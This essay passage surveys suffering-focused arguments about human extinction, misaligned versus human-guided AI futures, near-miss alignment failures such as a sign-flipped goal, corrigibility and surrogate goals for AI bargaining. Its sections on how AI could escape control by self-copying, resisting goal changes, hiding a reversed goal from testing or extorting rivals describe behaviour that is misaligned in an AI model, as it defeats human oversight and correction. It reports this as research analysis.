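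Brauner and Grosse-Holz also assume that other species would produce less of everything we care about, good and bad, because their goals would be so different from ours. This assumption lowers x further. DiGiovanni concludes that the present evidence does not robustly support an x above 1/p, and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not claim it does. They claim that the possibility of replacement should make pessimists less negative about preventing extinction, which is true even when x is not above 1/p. For example, if p is 10% and x is 2, the expected harm from others offsets a fifth of the harm from human settlement.

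Total utilitarians who are optimistic about humans settling space may need to revise their view in the other direction. If another species would settle space and live happily, human extinction would be a smaller loss than Bostrom's argument implies. The formula also leaves out the possibility that humans and aliens would both settle space and fight over it.

### Rescuing beings who suffer elsewhere

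The universe may already contain suffering that an advanced civilisation could relieve. Animals on other planets are the simplest example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider that basic physical matter might have some form of experience, or that we might live in a simulation and could affect beings outside it. They give most weight to discoveries that nobody has yet imagined.

They estimate the benefit and call their inputs wild guesses. They guess there is a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally. If it is, they assume future agents would devote a quarter of their altruistic effort to reducing the suffering or other bad things they found. These agents would also put 40 times as much effort into altruistic aims as into anti-altruistic ones, meaning aims directly opposed to what we would want after reflection. They also assume that a unit of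 effort prevents as much harm as an equal unit could create.

If 40 units of effort are altruistic and one is anti-altruistic, then on average 20% × 25% × 40, or 2 units, go into relief. That is twice the one unit that goes into creating harm.

DiGiovanni accepts the other inputs for the sake of argument but thinks the ratio should be at most 10:1. Then 10 altruistic units yield only half a unit of relief for each unit of harm, which reverses the verdict. Relief and harm balance at 20:1, but that figure depends on the other guesses. It would be 40:1 if the chance that the universe already contains beings who matter were 10% instead of 20%.

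DiGiovanni argues that the ratio is lower because many people who mean to do good would do it by spreading life, which could increase extreme suffering. Tomasik, for example, would expect that even if future generations came to care about sentience in basic physics, they would make physical processes more lively, which he thinks he would oppose after reflection. Nobody has data that could settle whether 40:1 or 10:1 is more accurate.

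More seriously, the estimate counts only harm that someone deliberately seeks to create. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that some of the most discussed risks of astronomical suffering involve harmful side effects. In the 40:1 case, side effects as bad as one more unit of deliberate harm would cancel the advantage. They also describe their result as an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering to absorb a quarter of all altruistic effort. DiGiovanni still counts possible rescues in favour of survival, since a technologically advanced civilisation could help with little effort even if it cared only slightly.

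### Selection for expansion

Whether human settlement of space would relieve more suffering than it causes depends on who settles it. In the essay series *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) argues that competition for space favours agents whose values encourage expansion, and that concern about suffering may become less common as a result.

A group that expands as soon as it can will claim more space than a group with equal technology that waits until it is confident that its settlements will not contain extreme suffering. This is true even if the first group began as a small minority. Members of the cautious group could join the expansionists and try to reform them, but the expansionists would have a reason to exclude these reformers if the reforms slowed expansion. Settlers could end up caring much less about suffering than the population they came from, without anyone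 changing their mind.

If this selection is strong, present human values are a poor guide to the values of a human settlement. Strong selection also weakens the argument about replacement, because the aliens who settle the most space would have gone through similar selection. Their settlement might then be about as bad as ours, and x would be close to 1. Since p cannot be higher than 1, the condition for preferring human survival would almost certainly fail. x would be much higher only if humans escaped the selection better than other species do.

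Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss several reasons why humane values might shape the far future. Paul Christiano argues that evolution among agents who plan far ahead favours patience rather than selfishness. Patient altruists would gather resources and work together to restrain selfish competitors. Carl Shulman adds that agents who want to create value would be at only a slight disadvantage against those who care only about expanding. Future generations might also coordinate to stop the competition. Tomasik finds Christiano's argument valid but notes that humane values have only mild control over the world today, and he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. DiGiovanni points out that agents who aren't altruistic might also be very patient, such as a dictator who could extend their own life indefinitely.

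Shulman's point is more reassuring for total utilitarians than for people with suffering-focused views. People who want to fill space with happy beings also have reasons to expand quickly, but those who would leave most of space empty, or settle it only under strict safeguards, would lose territory to faster competitors. Any estimate of the size of this effect would be guesswork, because humans have not yet begun to settle space on a large scale.

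### The ethics of exposing future people to risk

These choices can be assessed using the ethics of risk as well as expected totals. The ethics of risk, which Knutsson (2025) draws on in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, asks when it is acceptable to expose other people to possible harm. This is harder to justify when the harm may be severe, when the people at risk may not have consented, or when the benefits may go to someone else, perhaps the decision-maker. Knutsson adds that it is especially hard to justify risking severe harm for a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad.

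He gives the example of driving a badly injured person to hospital. Going faster than usual slightly endangers pedestrians, but this seems acceptable if it is likely to save the passenger from chronic pain. It would not be acceptable to endanger pedestrians in the same way just to make someone's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson argues that settling space to create happy lives has all of these troubling features. Future people cannot consent, and some might suffer more intensely than anyone can today. The people in a terrible future would also probably not be the same individuals as those in a wonderful one. The victims would therefore bear the harm for the sake of other people's chance of happiness rather than their own, and those other people would then never exist.

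Total utilitarians, who count missing happy lives as a loss, can reject this reasoning from the start. Knutsson thinks there is nothing bad about a lifeless planet remaining lifeless. The principle also applies to having a child, which exposes someone who cannot consent to a risk of severe suffering. Anyone who thinks parents usually act permissibly therefore needs to explain why creating future generations is different. One possible answer is the scale and severity of what could go wrong in space, but that answer again requires estimating probabilities.

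Knutsson regards the deaths and suffering of those alive at the time of extinction as personal disasters, and ten billion deaths as worse than ten million because there are more of them. He sees no separate moral concern in nobody being left. He treats the absence of future happy people like any other failure to create positive value. He doubts that a species, a culture or a body of knowledge has value beyond what it does for individuals, and thinks those who believe it does would still have to weigh that value against the risk of extreme suffering. If humans prevent their own extinction partly for their own benefit, they may also be exposing future beings to great harm for that benefit.

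In practice, he recommends trying to prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least do not increase it. His examples include preventing great wars, encouraging compassion and other desirable traits, and some AI safety work.

A vaccine that would stop a pathogen from killing everyone is a hard case for this advice. It would save billions of people from involuntary death, and Knutsson says such deaths deserve the same response as any other mass death. But it would also preserve the possibility of space settlement, and with it the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. Two people could accept all of Knutsson's considerations and still disagree about the vaccine, because he does not say how much weight each one should get.

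Gloor compares expected outcomes and reaches a similar practical judgement. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he calls efforts to reduce extinction risk unpromising for downside-focused views, except for AI alignment, and says that some may even be harmful by those standards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people with a very strong, settled and unusual priority for preventing bad things to find targeted work against extinction roughly neutral, though with great uncertainty. They are more favourable to work that also prevents catastrophes humanity would survive. Tomasik advises people to focus on making an intergalactic future more humane if it happens, rather than on ensuring that it happens.

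## Judging the effect of misaligned AI

An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would probably leave space empty, but a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would probably go on to settle space. For someone who counts only suffering, the pathogen would prevent suffering on a cosmic scale, while the AI system would replace humanity with another civilisation.

As with replacement by another species, someone who thinks human space settlement would be harmful should still prefer human survival if the replacement's settlement would be more than 1/p times as bad, where p is the chance that the replacement settles space. This chance is probably much higher for a misaligned superintelligence than for another species. With an invented figure of 90%, the AI's settlement would only need to be more than about 1.1 times as bad as the human one. The threshold is even lower if humans might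 never settle space. Suppose they have a 60% chance of doing so when they keep control of AI, which is also an invented figure. AI takeover then means more expected suffering if the AI's settlement would be more than two-thirds as bad as the human one.

This reasoning assumes a system with lasting, far-reaching goals. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* uses the paperclip maximiser as a toy example but calls it almost certainly too simplistic, because an uncontrolled AI might not be a unified agent with one precise goal. A system that killed humanity and then broke down, or had no use for anything beyond Earth, would leave space as empty as the pathogen would.

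### Sentient tools

A superintelligence would need many subordinate systems, such as construction robots, programs that design experiments and parts of its own reasoning. Writers on the subject call those that can suffer "suffering subroutines". Sotala and Gloor argue from evolution that an AI might create them. Pain guides behaviour in many kinds of animals, so it may be the simplest way to steer an agent away from damage. An AI looking for efficient workers might settle on the same method and would have no evolved empathy to discourage it from doing so.

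Such workers might have little happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts escape, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activity that builds skills and relationships. An AI that supplied everything its workers needed might find it useful for them to feel fear but not joy.

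Tomasik finds it plausible that robots would feel something like stress and fear if they avoided danger roughly as animals do. A designer could switch off the fear of injury in a robot built for battle, but the robot might still be distressed by failing at its task.

He also gives a reason to expect fewer of these minds. Building factories on unfamiliar planets would take adaptable intelligence, but running them might take only simple machines that repeat fixed steps and face few accidents and no hunger or predators. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's observation that human consciousness accompanies new tasks that demand attention. A system with expert knowledge of every field might manage without consciousness, much as an experienced driver handles a familiar road with little attention. Suffering would then occur mostly during construction and research, unless the AI's goal itself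 required endless complex computation.

Suffering of this kind would therefore occur on a large scale only if pain served a function that the AI continued to need, and did so with fewer resources than the alternatives. David Pearce has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", moving between better and worse states without ever suffering. If these minds worked just as well, an indifferent AI might happen to build them, but it would have no reason to search for them once it had a working design that involved pain.

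### Detailed simulations

An AI might also create suffering minds to study them. Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about human psychology, and then deletes them. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common alien civilisations are. A faithful simulation of Earth's history would repeat hundreds of millions of years of predation, starvation and disease.

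DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that detail makes a simulation both more useful and more likely to contain sentient beings. Removing any suffering might take extra effort or make the results less accurate, so an AI that cared only about the results would leave it in.

Physical limits may restrict how much suffering an AI could cause by simulating worlds for research. Tomasik doubts that a computer smaller than a planet could reproduce the planet's exact physics. If he is right, an AI with billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds exactly, and it would probably use rougher models instead. He suggests that it might model most of a planet crudely and save the detail for important structures such as living cells. This would save computation but keep the detail in the parts that might suffer. However, ecologists already get reasonable results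 from very coarse models of ecosystems. If such models were good enough for the AI's purposes, its research might involve hardly any suffering.

### Conflict and threats

A single AI system could cause suffering through its tools and simulations, but conflict requires at least two powerful actors, such as rival AI systems, or an AI from Earth and an alien civilisation. DiGiovanni argues that the causes of war between rational opponents would apply to AI systems too. For instance, each side may hide its strength or be unable to make promises that the other can trust. If they failed to reach a compromise, one might create suffering as a tactic even though neither valued it for its own sake.

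Sotala and Gloor consider extortion, in which an AI creates, or threatens to create, large numbers of suffering minds to win concessions from an opponent that cares about suffering. The threat would not work on an opponent that doesn't care, so two paperclip maximisers could not extort each other this way, though they could destroy each other's factories. A world shared by aligned and misaligned AI systems could therefore be more dangerous, in this respect, than one in which every system was indifferent to suffering.

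Some systems might also come to value harm for its own sake. DiGiovanni suggests that training could favour vengefulness for the same reasons evolution favoured it in humans, or that systems trained on human writing could imitate it. He cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example of such imitation. The chatbot's behaviour is evidence that a language model can produce vengeful text, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would pursue revenge for millions of years.

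### Indifference and the cost of avoiding suffering

Except for those caused by threats or malice, these harms are all by-products. An AI that gave suffering no weight could cause them without hating anyone. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which owners generally did not seek the suffering they caused but permitted it because they gave their victims no moral consideration.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that painless workers would produce 0.1% less than workers who suffer. An indifferent AI would never accept that loss, while one that cared slightly about suffering probably would. If painless workers were at least as productive, even the indifferent AI might use them. If they produced 90% less, many human societies might not use them either. Indifference therefore does the most harm when preventing suffering would reduce output only slightly.

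### Whether computers can suffer

Nearly all of this suffering would be in computers, so it could occur only if computers can suffer, which is disputed. The evidence from animals is indirect. Sotala and Gloor cite a committee of the US National Research Council, which argued that we should consider at least all vertebrates capable of feeling pain. This suggests that many kinds of brain can produce pain, but it doesn't show that anything other than a brain can.

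The number of suffering subroutines would also depend on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI would incidentally create huge numbers of them. If suffering requires a specific kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, far fewer programs could suffer.

Tomasik thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that an agent with far more general intelligence than a human has morally relevant consciousness. He also cites researchers who argue that emotion may be central to intelligence, partly because the two are probably inseparable in humans. But evolution may have linked emotion and intelligence in humans for reasons that don't apply to machines.

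None of these arguments provides a probability that computers can suffer. That probability, c, affects how much is at stake and can also affect which future has more expected suffering. If computers can suffer, let A be the amount of digital suffering under misaligned AI and H the amount under human guidance. Let B be the suffering of animals and other biological beings that humans would take into space. The expected suffering is cA under misaligned AI and cH + B under human guidance, so human guidance is better only if c(A − H) is greater than B.

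With invented values of 120 for A, 100 for H and 5 for B, c would have to be above 25% to favour human guidance. If H is greater than A, no value of c favours it. If computers cannot suffer, a misaligned AI that killed every animal would leave almost nobody to suffer. Someone who counts only suffering would then have to judge it much as they judge the pathogen.

### What aligned AI could prevent

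Some of the suffering that Sotala and Gloor worry about would come from ordinary competition and cruelty, without a misaligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could prevent this suffering by becoming a "singleton", a single decision-maker with authority over everyone else.

Sotala and Gloor give the example of an economy of digital workers copied from human brains. Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy copies might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. If it didn't, firms that refused to use miserable workers would lose to firms that used them, even if every owner disliked the result. A singleton could prevent this by ending the competition.

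Better technology could also make cruelty easier. People have often enjoyed cruelty as public entertainment, as at the Roman games. Today, a computer game player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If future opponents could suffer, they might greatly outnumber the players. Sotala and Gloor discuss a reply by the writer Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and will give up cruel practices such as factory farming once kinder ones become more efficient. West concedes that the same desire for efficiency could produce games full of sentient victims.

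The hopeful part of this case depends on an aligned AI being compassionate, which alignment does not guarantee. An AI that shared its makers' values would be indifferent to non-human minds if its makers were. If it gave everyone alive a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions, some would use that power cruelly.

Even an AI devoted to total utilitarianism might build robots that suffer. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, taking a day to design painless robots would lose almost 10¹⁹ potential lives, and an AI that took the estimate literally might consider the suffering of the first settlers small by comparison.

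DiGiovanni thinks solving alignment would remove one acute danger and give people a better chance to deliberate before they settle space. But he doubts that alignment work is robustly positive for reducing s-risks. Humans might spread sentient life without doing much about its suffering, and malevolent people might use controllable AI. Partial success might also end in a near miss, an AI whose goals are close to human values but wrong in a way that produces much suffering.

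### Comparing misaligned and human-guided futures

If artificial minds can suffer, whether a human-guided future would contain less suffering than one shaped by misaligned AI depends on how many such minds each would contain and how much they would suffer on average. Human guidance would probably reduce the average, since most humans have some empathy. It could also increase the number, because humans value conscious experience and many would want to create more of it. If a human-guided civilisation had 20 times as many sentient minds as a misaligned one, its minds would have to suffer less than a twentieth as much on average for its total suffering to be lower.

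Tomasik has tried to quantify the whole comparison, using numbers he describes as "made-up estimates" in arbitrary units. The table combines two of his entries on wild animals. He does not give column totals, so those shown are sums of his figures.

| Source of suffering | Misaligned AI | Human-guided AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | 20 | 30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | 80 | 60 |
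| Strange or extreme projects | 10 | – |
| Simulations that humans value for their own sake | – | 100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | – | 15 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | 3.2 |
| Creating more universe, if physics allows it | 100 | 70 |
| Suffering prevented through unforeseen discoveries | – | −50 |
| Total | 210 | 228.2 |

By these figures, misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than human-guided AI. Tomasik expects human empathy to make scientific experiments less painful, but he gives human-guided AI the higher figure for suffering subroutines because complex human values may require more of them. His largest figure for human-guided AI is for simulations, such as violent games with conscious monsters. He thinks humans might run so many simulations that the horrific ones would add up, though he does not expect most to involve intense suffering.

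Small changes to the entries reverse the result. Lowering the entry for valued simulations from 100 to 75, for example, would reduce the human total to about 203. The most speculative entries, the creation of more universe and unforeseen discoveries, matter even more. Without them, the totals would be 110 for misaligned AI and 208.2 for human-guided AI. Tomasik also considers an AI whose goal is to minimise something and which would therefore shrink the universe if it could. Such an AI might prevent 50 units where the table has it causing 100, which would reduce its total to 60. He guesses, however, that minimisers are less common than maximisers.

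He warns that the analysis has "huge error bars" and may leave out a consideration that outweighs all the others. The figures help show which assumptions matter, but they are guesses, so the 18-unit difference between the two columns is no reason to prefer misaligned AI.

Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding considers it unclear which would be worse for s-risks, and says that years of debate have produced no consensus.

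Stafforini, in *My beliefs, updated*, is much more confident. He gives only a 5% chance that, after thinking about the problem for another ten years, he would expect less suffering under human control. He gives only a 10% chance that human settlement of space would cause net suffering. If he means that suffering would exceed happiness, the two answers are compatible, because a happy civilisation could still contain more suffering than one with few sentient minds. Both men's estimates are personal judgements, and the gap between 52% and 5% shows how little the available arguments constrain them.

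### Why total utilitarians need a different comparison

A total utilitarian can prefer human guidance to misaligned AI even if human guidance would lead to more suffering. Suppose, using invented figures, that human guidance would produce the flawed paradise from the earlier table, with 9,900,000 units of happiness and 100,000 of suffering, while a misaligned AI would produce 1,000 units of happiness and 50,000 of suffering. A total utilitarian values the human-guided future at 9,800,000 units and the misaligned one at −49,000. Someone who counts only suffering prefers the misaligned one because it contains half as much suffering.

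Many people with suffering-focused views would agree with the total utilitarian. At an exchange rate of 100, the human-guided future is worth −100,000 and the misaligned one −4,999,000. A person with this rate would rather space stayed empty, but would still have a strong reason to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. In this example, human guidance is better up to an exchange rate of about 198. Suffering-focused views that include rights against killing give a further reason to prevent the takeover, which would probably kill everyone alive.

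Total utilitarians do need to know how much happiness a misaligned AI would create. Tomasik expects advanced AI systems to have rich inner lives, and he imagines a misaligned AI and its helpers spreading through the galaxy and fulfilling "their grandest hopes and dreams". If that fulfilment counted as happiness and there were enough of it, a total utilitarian would consider the loss of human control much less bad. In the example, the AI's civilisation would need 9,850,000 units of happiness to match the human-guided future. An AI with goals unrelated to happiness would produce that much only by coincidence, unless happy minds were the most efficient workers.

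### Loss of control as a near-term problem

Expectations about when advanced AI will arrive have shifted a great deal since Tomasik began writing about it. Around 2014, he thought there was roughly a 75% chance that humans would build human-level AI within about 300 years, barring a major disaster. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that DiGiovanni cites, the median estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2059. That survey predates several years of rapid progress, so it is a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

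DiGiovanni gives two reasons why advanced AI could escape human control. First, developers can copy software, so a capable system can multiply and gain influence much faster than a human workforce. Second, a system with its own goals would have a reason to stop anyone from changing them, since a changed system would no longer pursue them. The first AI able to outcompete its rivals and resist human interference could determine what happens for a very long time, leaving people only a limited period to influence its goals.

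Humans could lose control to AI without a sudden leap in its intelligence. Tomasik thinks even a human-level system might take over human infrastructure if it could spread copies of itself across the internet. He also describes a slower route in which AI systems become valuable trading partners, put humans out of business by being more productive, and gradually gain political power.

These concerns motivate calls for a pause in AI development. Vinding explains that supporters of a pause think safety research is far from sufficient for humans to keep control, and that researchers need time to catch up. He agrees that preventing horrific AI-controlled futures is extremely urgent, but thinks preventing horrific human-controlled futures is about equally urgent. He therefore objects to discussions that treat human control as good and its loss as bad. He is highly uncertain whether any realistic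 pause would be beneficial overall, and suspects that other work would do more to reduce future suffering.

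## Choosing between kinds of AI alignment work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI, so progress in this research does not necessarily reduce the risk of suffering.

An AI that does what its makers want may still cause or permit enormous suffering, so alignment is not sufficient to prevent the worst outcomes. Nor is it necessary, because people might prevent them without giving an AI human goals, for instance by making it less prone to destructive conflict. DiGiovanni thinks this may require only coarse control over an AI's preferences. Bringing the chance of misalignment close to zero, by contrast, may require developers to change how they build AI altogether.

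### How alignment can go almost right

The simplest near miss is a reversed goal. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a toy case he calls SignFlip. Developers tell an AI to maximise V, a perfect mathematical description of what humans value. An error, such as a cosmic ray striking the computer's memory, inserts a minus sign, so the AI maximises −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. The more accurately V describes human values, the worse the result. The same error in a paperclip maximiser would only produce an AI that avoided making paperclips.

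A harmless version of this has already happened. DiGiovanni cites a 2019 case in which OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as possible. Tomasik gives a human example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. A member of Hillary Clinton's staff meant to warn a colleague that an email from hackers was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped the hackers get in and did more damage than a reply of gibberish would have.

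An AI could also pursue roughly the right goal with a flawed idea of what it involves. In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it misunderstands happiness slightly and builds brains prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each mind would suffer far less than in SignFlip, because the AI would not be trying to cause suffering.

Gloor worries that developers might also build in a definition of who can suffer that leaves out, for example, digital minds resembling insects. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but one with human values would probably create more of them, perhaps in simulations of nature or as characters in virtual reality games. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues more broadly that aligning AI with society's present values would risk preserving and amplifying society's moral failings.

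A wider definition could make some near misses worse. Based on neuron counts, Tomasik calculates that a computer might simulate about 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who thinks a cow's suffering matters more than 1/28 as much as a human's should therefore think a MisconfiguredMinds future full of cows is worse than one full of humans. In that scenario, campaigners who had persuaded people to care about cows would have made things worse by their own standards.

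An AI might also faithfully serve owners who are cruel or careless. Gloor calls this a near miss only in a loose sense, because the technical work has succeeded. DiGiovanni points out that progress in alignment would give malevolent people control over a powerful technology. They could not use an AI that nobody could control. He cites research showing that sadism tends to occur together with narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, so people who want to cause suffering may be unusually good at gaining power.

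Finally, opponents can threaten an AI that cares about people by threatening to make people suffer. Gloor notes that an aligned AI would never create such suffering itself, but a rival might threaten to do so in the hope of getting the aligned AI's resources.

Gloor expects the vast majority of near misses to contain no more suffering than a typical future under misaligned AI. Tomasik suggests that some might contain less. An AI with slightly wrong values might still have learned to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever it was useful. The near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient minds than a well-aligned AI would. The main concern is a small number of extreme cases that resemble SignFlip, and Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether they make near misses worse overall than ordinary misalignment.

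### The break-even probability of a near miss

Suppose alignment work succeeds in replacing a misaligned AI with one whose goals are at least close to human values. Let M be the expected suffering under misaligned AI, G the expected suffering under well-aligned AI, and N the expected suffering in a near miss. If the chance of a near miss is q and the AI is otherwise well aligned, expected suffering after the work is qN + (1 − q)G. The work makes no difference to expected suffering when this equals M, which gives

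q = (M − G)/(N − G).

The work reduces expected suffering if the true chance of a near miss is below q, and increases it if the chance is above q. With invented values of 10 for M, 2 for G and 1,000 for N, q is 8/998, or about 0.8%. Only N changes in the table.

| Suffering in a near miss (N, invented) | Break-even probability (q) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.08% |
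| 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

Once N is much larger than the other values, multiplying it by ten divides q by about ten. A smaller benefit from good alignment also lowers q. If G were 9 instead of 2, q would fall to about 0.1% at an N of 1,000. If G were higher than M, as in Tasomik's made-up estimates for human-guided and misaligned AI, even a zero chance of a near miss would not be low enough.

On Reducing Suffering, Tomasik makes a similar calculation about whether it helps for anyone to hold values that oppose suffering. He supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Preventing all of it would avert a millionth of the maximum, while SignFlip would cause the maximum, so a chance of SignFlip above one in a million would outweigh the benefit. He calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that concern for suffering is beneficial,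 at least among people who can study these problems. He is less sure that developers should explicitly write this concern into an AI's goals.

The problem is more serious for people who want to minimise something rare than for those who want to maximise it. An AI that mistakenly minimised happiness would destroy little of it in a universe that would have contained little anyway, but one that mistakenly maximised suffering could make things worse almost without limit. A total utilitarian has to consider both possibilities. Suppose the well-aligned future also contains 1,000 units of happiness and the others contain none. The three futures are then worth 998, −10 and −1,000 to a total utilitarian, who could accept a near-miss chance of just over 50%. If each unit of suffering counted as much as 100 units of happiness, the limit would be about 1.8%.

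More alignment research could first raise the risk of a near miss and later lower it. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of both 0% and 100% and peaks in between. A near miss cannot happen without any alignment research, because nobody tries to give an AI human values, or with perfect research, because the AI gets exactly those values. The following invented probabilities, combined with the values above, show the effect on total expected suffering.

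| Amount of alignment research | Misaligned | Near miss | Well aligned | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 90% | 1% | 9% | 19.2 |
| Moderate | 50% | 2% | 48% | 26.0 |
| Thorough | 10% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 7.8 |

Someone who cared only about reducing suffering would want either thorough alignment research or very little, and would least want it to stop halfway. Nobody knows where the field now stands between these extremes.

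### Whether near misses are too improbable to matter

Sceptics can reply that near misses this bad will almost certainly never happen. Tomasik himself hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and developers could guard against human mistakes by running sanity checks and having independent teams describe the goal separately. A completely reversed goal should also be easy to notice in testing, unless the AI hid it. It is hard to see how alignment research that was merely 95% complete would lead to either of Tomasik's cases. DiGiovanni acknowledges two broader reasons to think s-risks very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering.

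These are good reasons to assign a low probability, but the probability also has to be below q. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a near miss is low enough if N is 1,000 and far too high if N is a million. But anyone can make alignment work look harmful by choosing a large enough N, and no evidence constrains that choice, so the calculation is a poor reason to oppose alignment research.

The risk of near misses is a better reason to favor some kinds of alignment research over others than to oppose alignment research altogether. Making near misses less likely or less harmful helps whatever the true values are. Companies will also try to align their AI systems whether or not people with suffering-focused views take part, since customers want products that do what they ask. People with these views can therefore probably influence how companies pursue alignment more than whether they pursue it.

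### Systems that accept correction

Researchers call an AI "corrigible" if it lets people correct it, change its goals or switch it off. Gloor favours work on corrigibility because it gives people longer to notice a flaw before it becomes permanent. Corrigibility would help most if the AI's goals were reversed or badly specified. It could also help if the AI's definition of who can suffer were too narrow, provided people later recognised the mistake. It would do little about cruel owners, because they would be the ones making the corrections.

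Suppose the chance of a near miss is 5%, with the same invented values as before. Expected suffering after alignment work is then about 52, compared with 10 under misaligned AI. If corrigibility let people turn nine out of ten near misses into well-aligned systems, the chance of a near miss would fall to 0.5% and expected suffering to about 7, so alignment work would reduce expected suffering instead of increasing it.

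Gloor also likes approaches in which an AI estimates what a human overseer would decide after thinking for a very long time. He expects these to avoid more bad decisions than training on an overseer's immediate reactions. He calls his preferences among technical approaches informed guesses. As of 2026, they still rest on argument, because a direct test would require a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals. Total utilitarians also have strong reason to fund this work, since an uncorrected flaw could prevent most of the happiness they hope for.

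### Early systems with limited goals

Gloor thinks it is very important that early AI designs, which may be flawed or incomplete, do not try to encode all human values. Developers might first build a system that has little impact on the world beyond making it more stable and preventing arms races. This would give people more time to decide what they want from more ambitious systems. An AI with no representation of human values cannot pursue their opposite, so this strategy directly addresses SignFlip. It would also avoid MisconfiguredMinds, because nobody would ask the system to fill space with happy creatures.

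The strategy works only if the system stays within its limits and nobody else builds a more ambitious one in the meantime. Nobody has shown that a system could stay this limited and still be powerful enough to prevent an arms race.

A total utilitarian could support limited systems as a first step. By Bostrom's reasoning about delay, waiting a few decades would lose very little value, and it may greatly improve the chance of success. But total utilitarians who want to fill space with happy lives would eventually want an AI that pursued this goal, while some people with suffering-focused views would be content if no one ever built one.

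### Designs that fail without extreme harm

"Worst-case AI safety" means prioritizing designs that are least likely to fail in especially terrible ways. Tomasik recommends research on separation from hyperexistential risk, the principle of keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than extinction. For example, developers might avoid storing a detailed description of suffering where a single error could make it the AI's goal, or avoid training methods that encourage spite or vengefulness.

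This work could be useful even to someone who expects alignment to fail, because some misaligned systems would cause much more suffering than others. As of 2026, the evidence for it is mainly arguments and small accidents such as OpenAI's 2019 bug. The bug shows that developers can reverse a training signal by mistake, but it is little evidence of how often such a mistake would survive in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk.

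Total utilitarians would fund some of this work too. Gloor expects them to lose interest once researchers have dealt with the obvious worst failures, whereas a downside-focused person would still consider reducing the probability of such failures from very small to extremely small as important as anything else.

A hypothetical comparison shows why. One project lowers the chance of a near miss from 0.1% to 0.01% and raises the chance of well-aligned AI by the same amount. Another shifts one percentage point of probability from misaligned to well-aligned AI. With the earlier values, the first project prevents about 0.9 units of suffering and the second only 0.08. A total utilitarian would value the first at about 1.8 units and the second at about 10.

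### Surrogate goals

Bargaining research addresses threats and conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni considers this work neglected even compared with alignment. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from anything its owner cares about.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) explains surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his company. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the company unless it leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses money and Bob's business suffers. Bob therefore tells his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about stopping the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the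 same and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out this threat.

In the same way, an AI that cares about people could care just as much about preventing some harmless event. A hostile AI could then threaten to cause that event rather than to create suffering minds.

Bob's plan depends on Alice believing that his agent really has the surrogate goal. Even if she does, she has no reason to switch to threatening that goal, since both threats work equally well. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice failed to understand the surrogate goal, this would change how the agent responds to threats that could really hurt him. Alice has less reason to resist a surrogate goal than a policy of never giving in to threats, because the surrogate goal doesn't leave her worse off.

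Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled each language model 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to each kind of threat.

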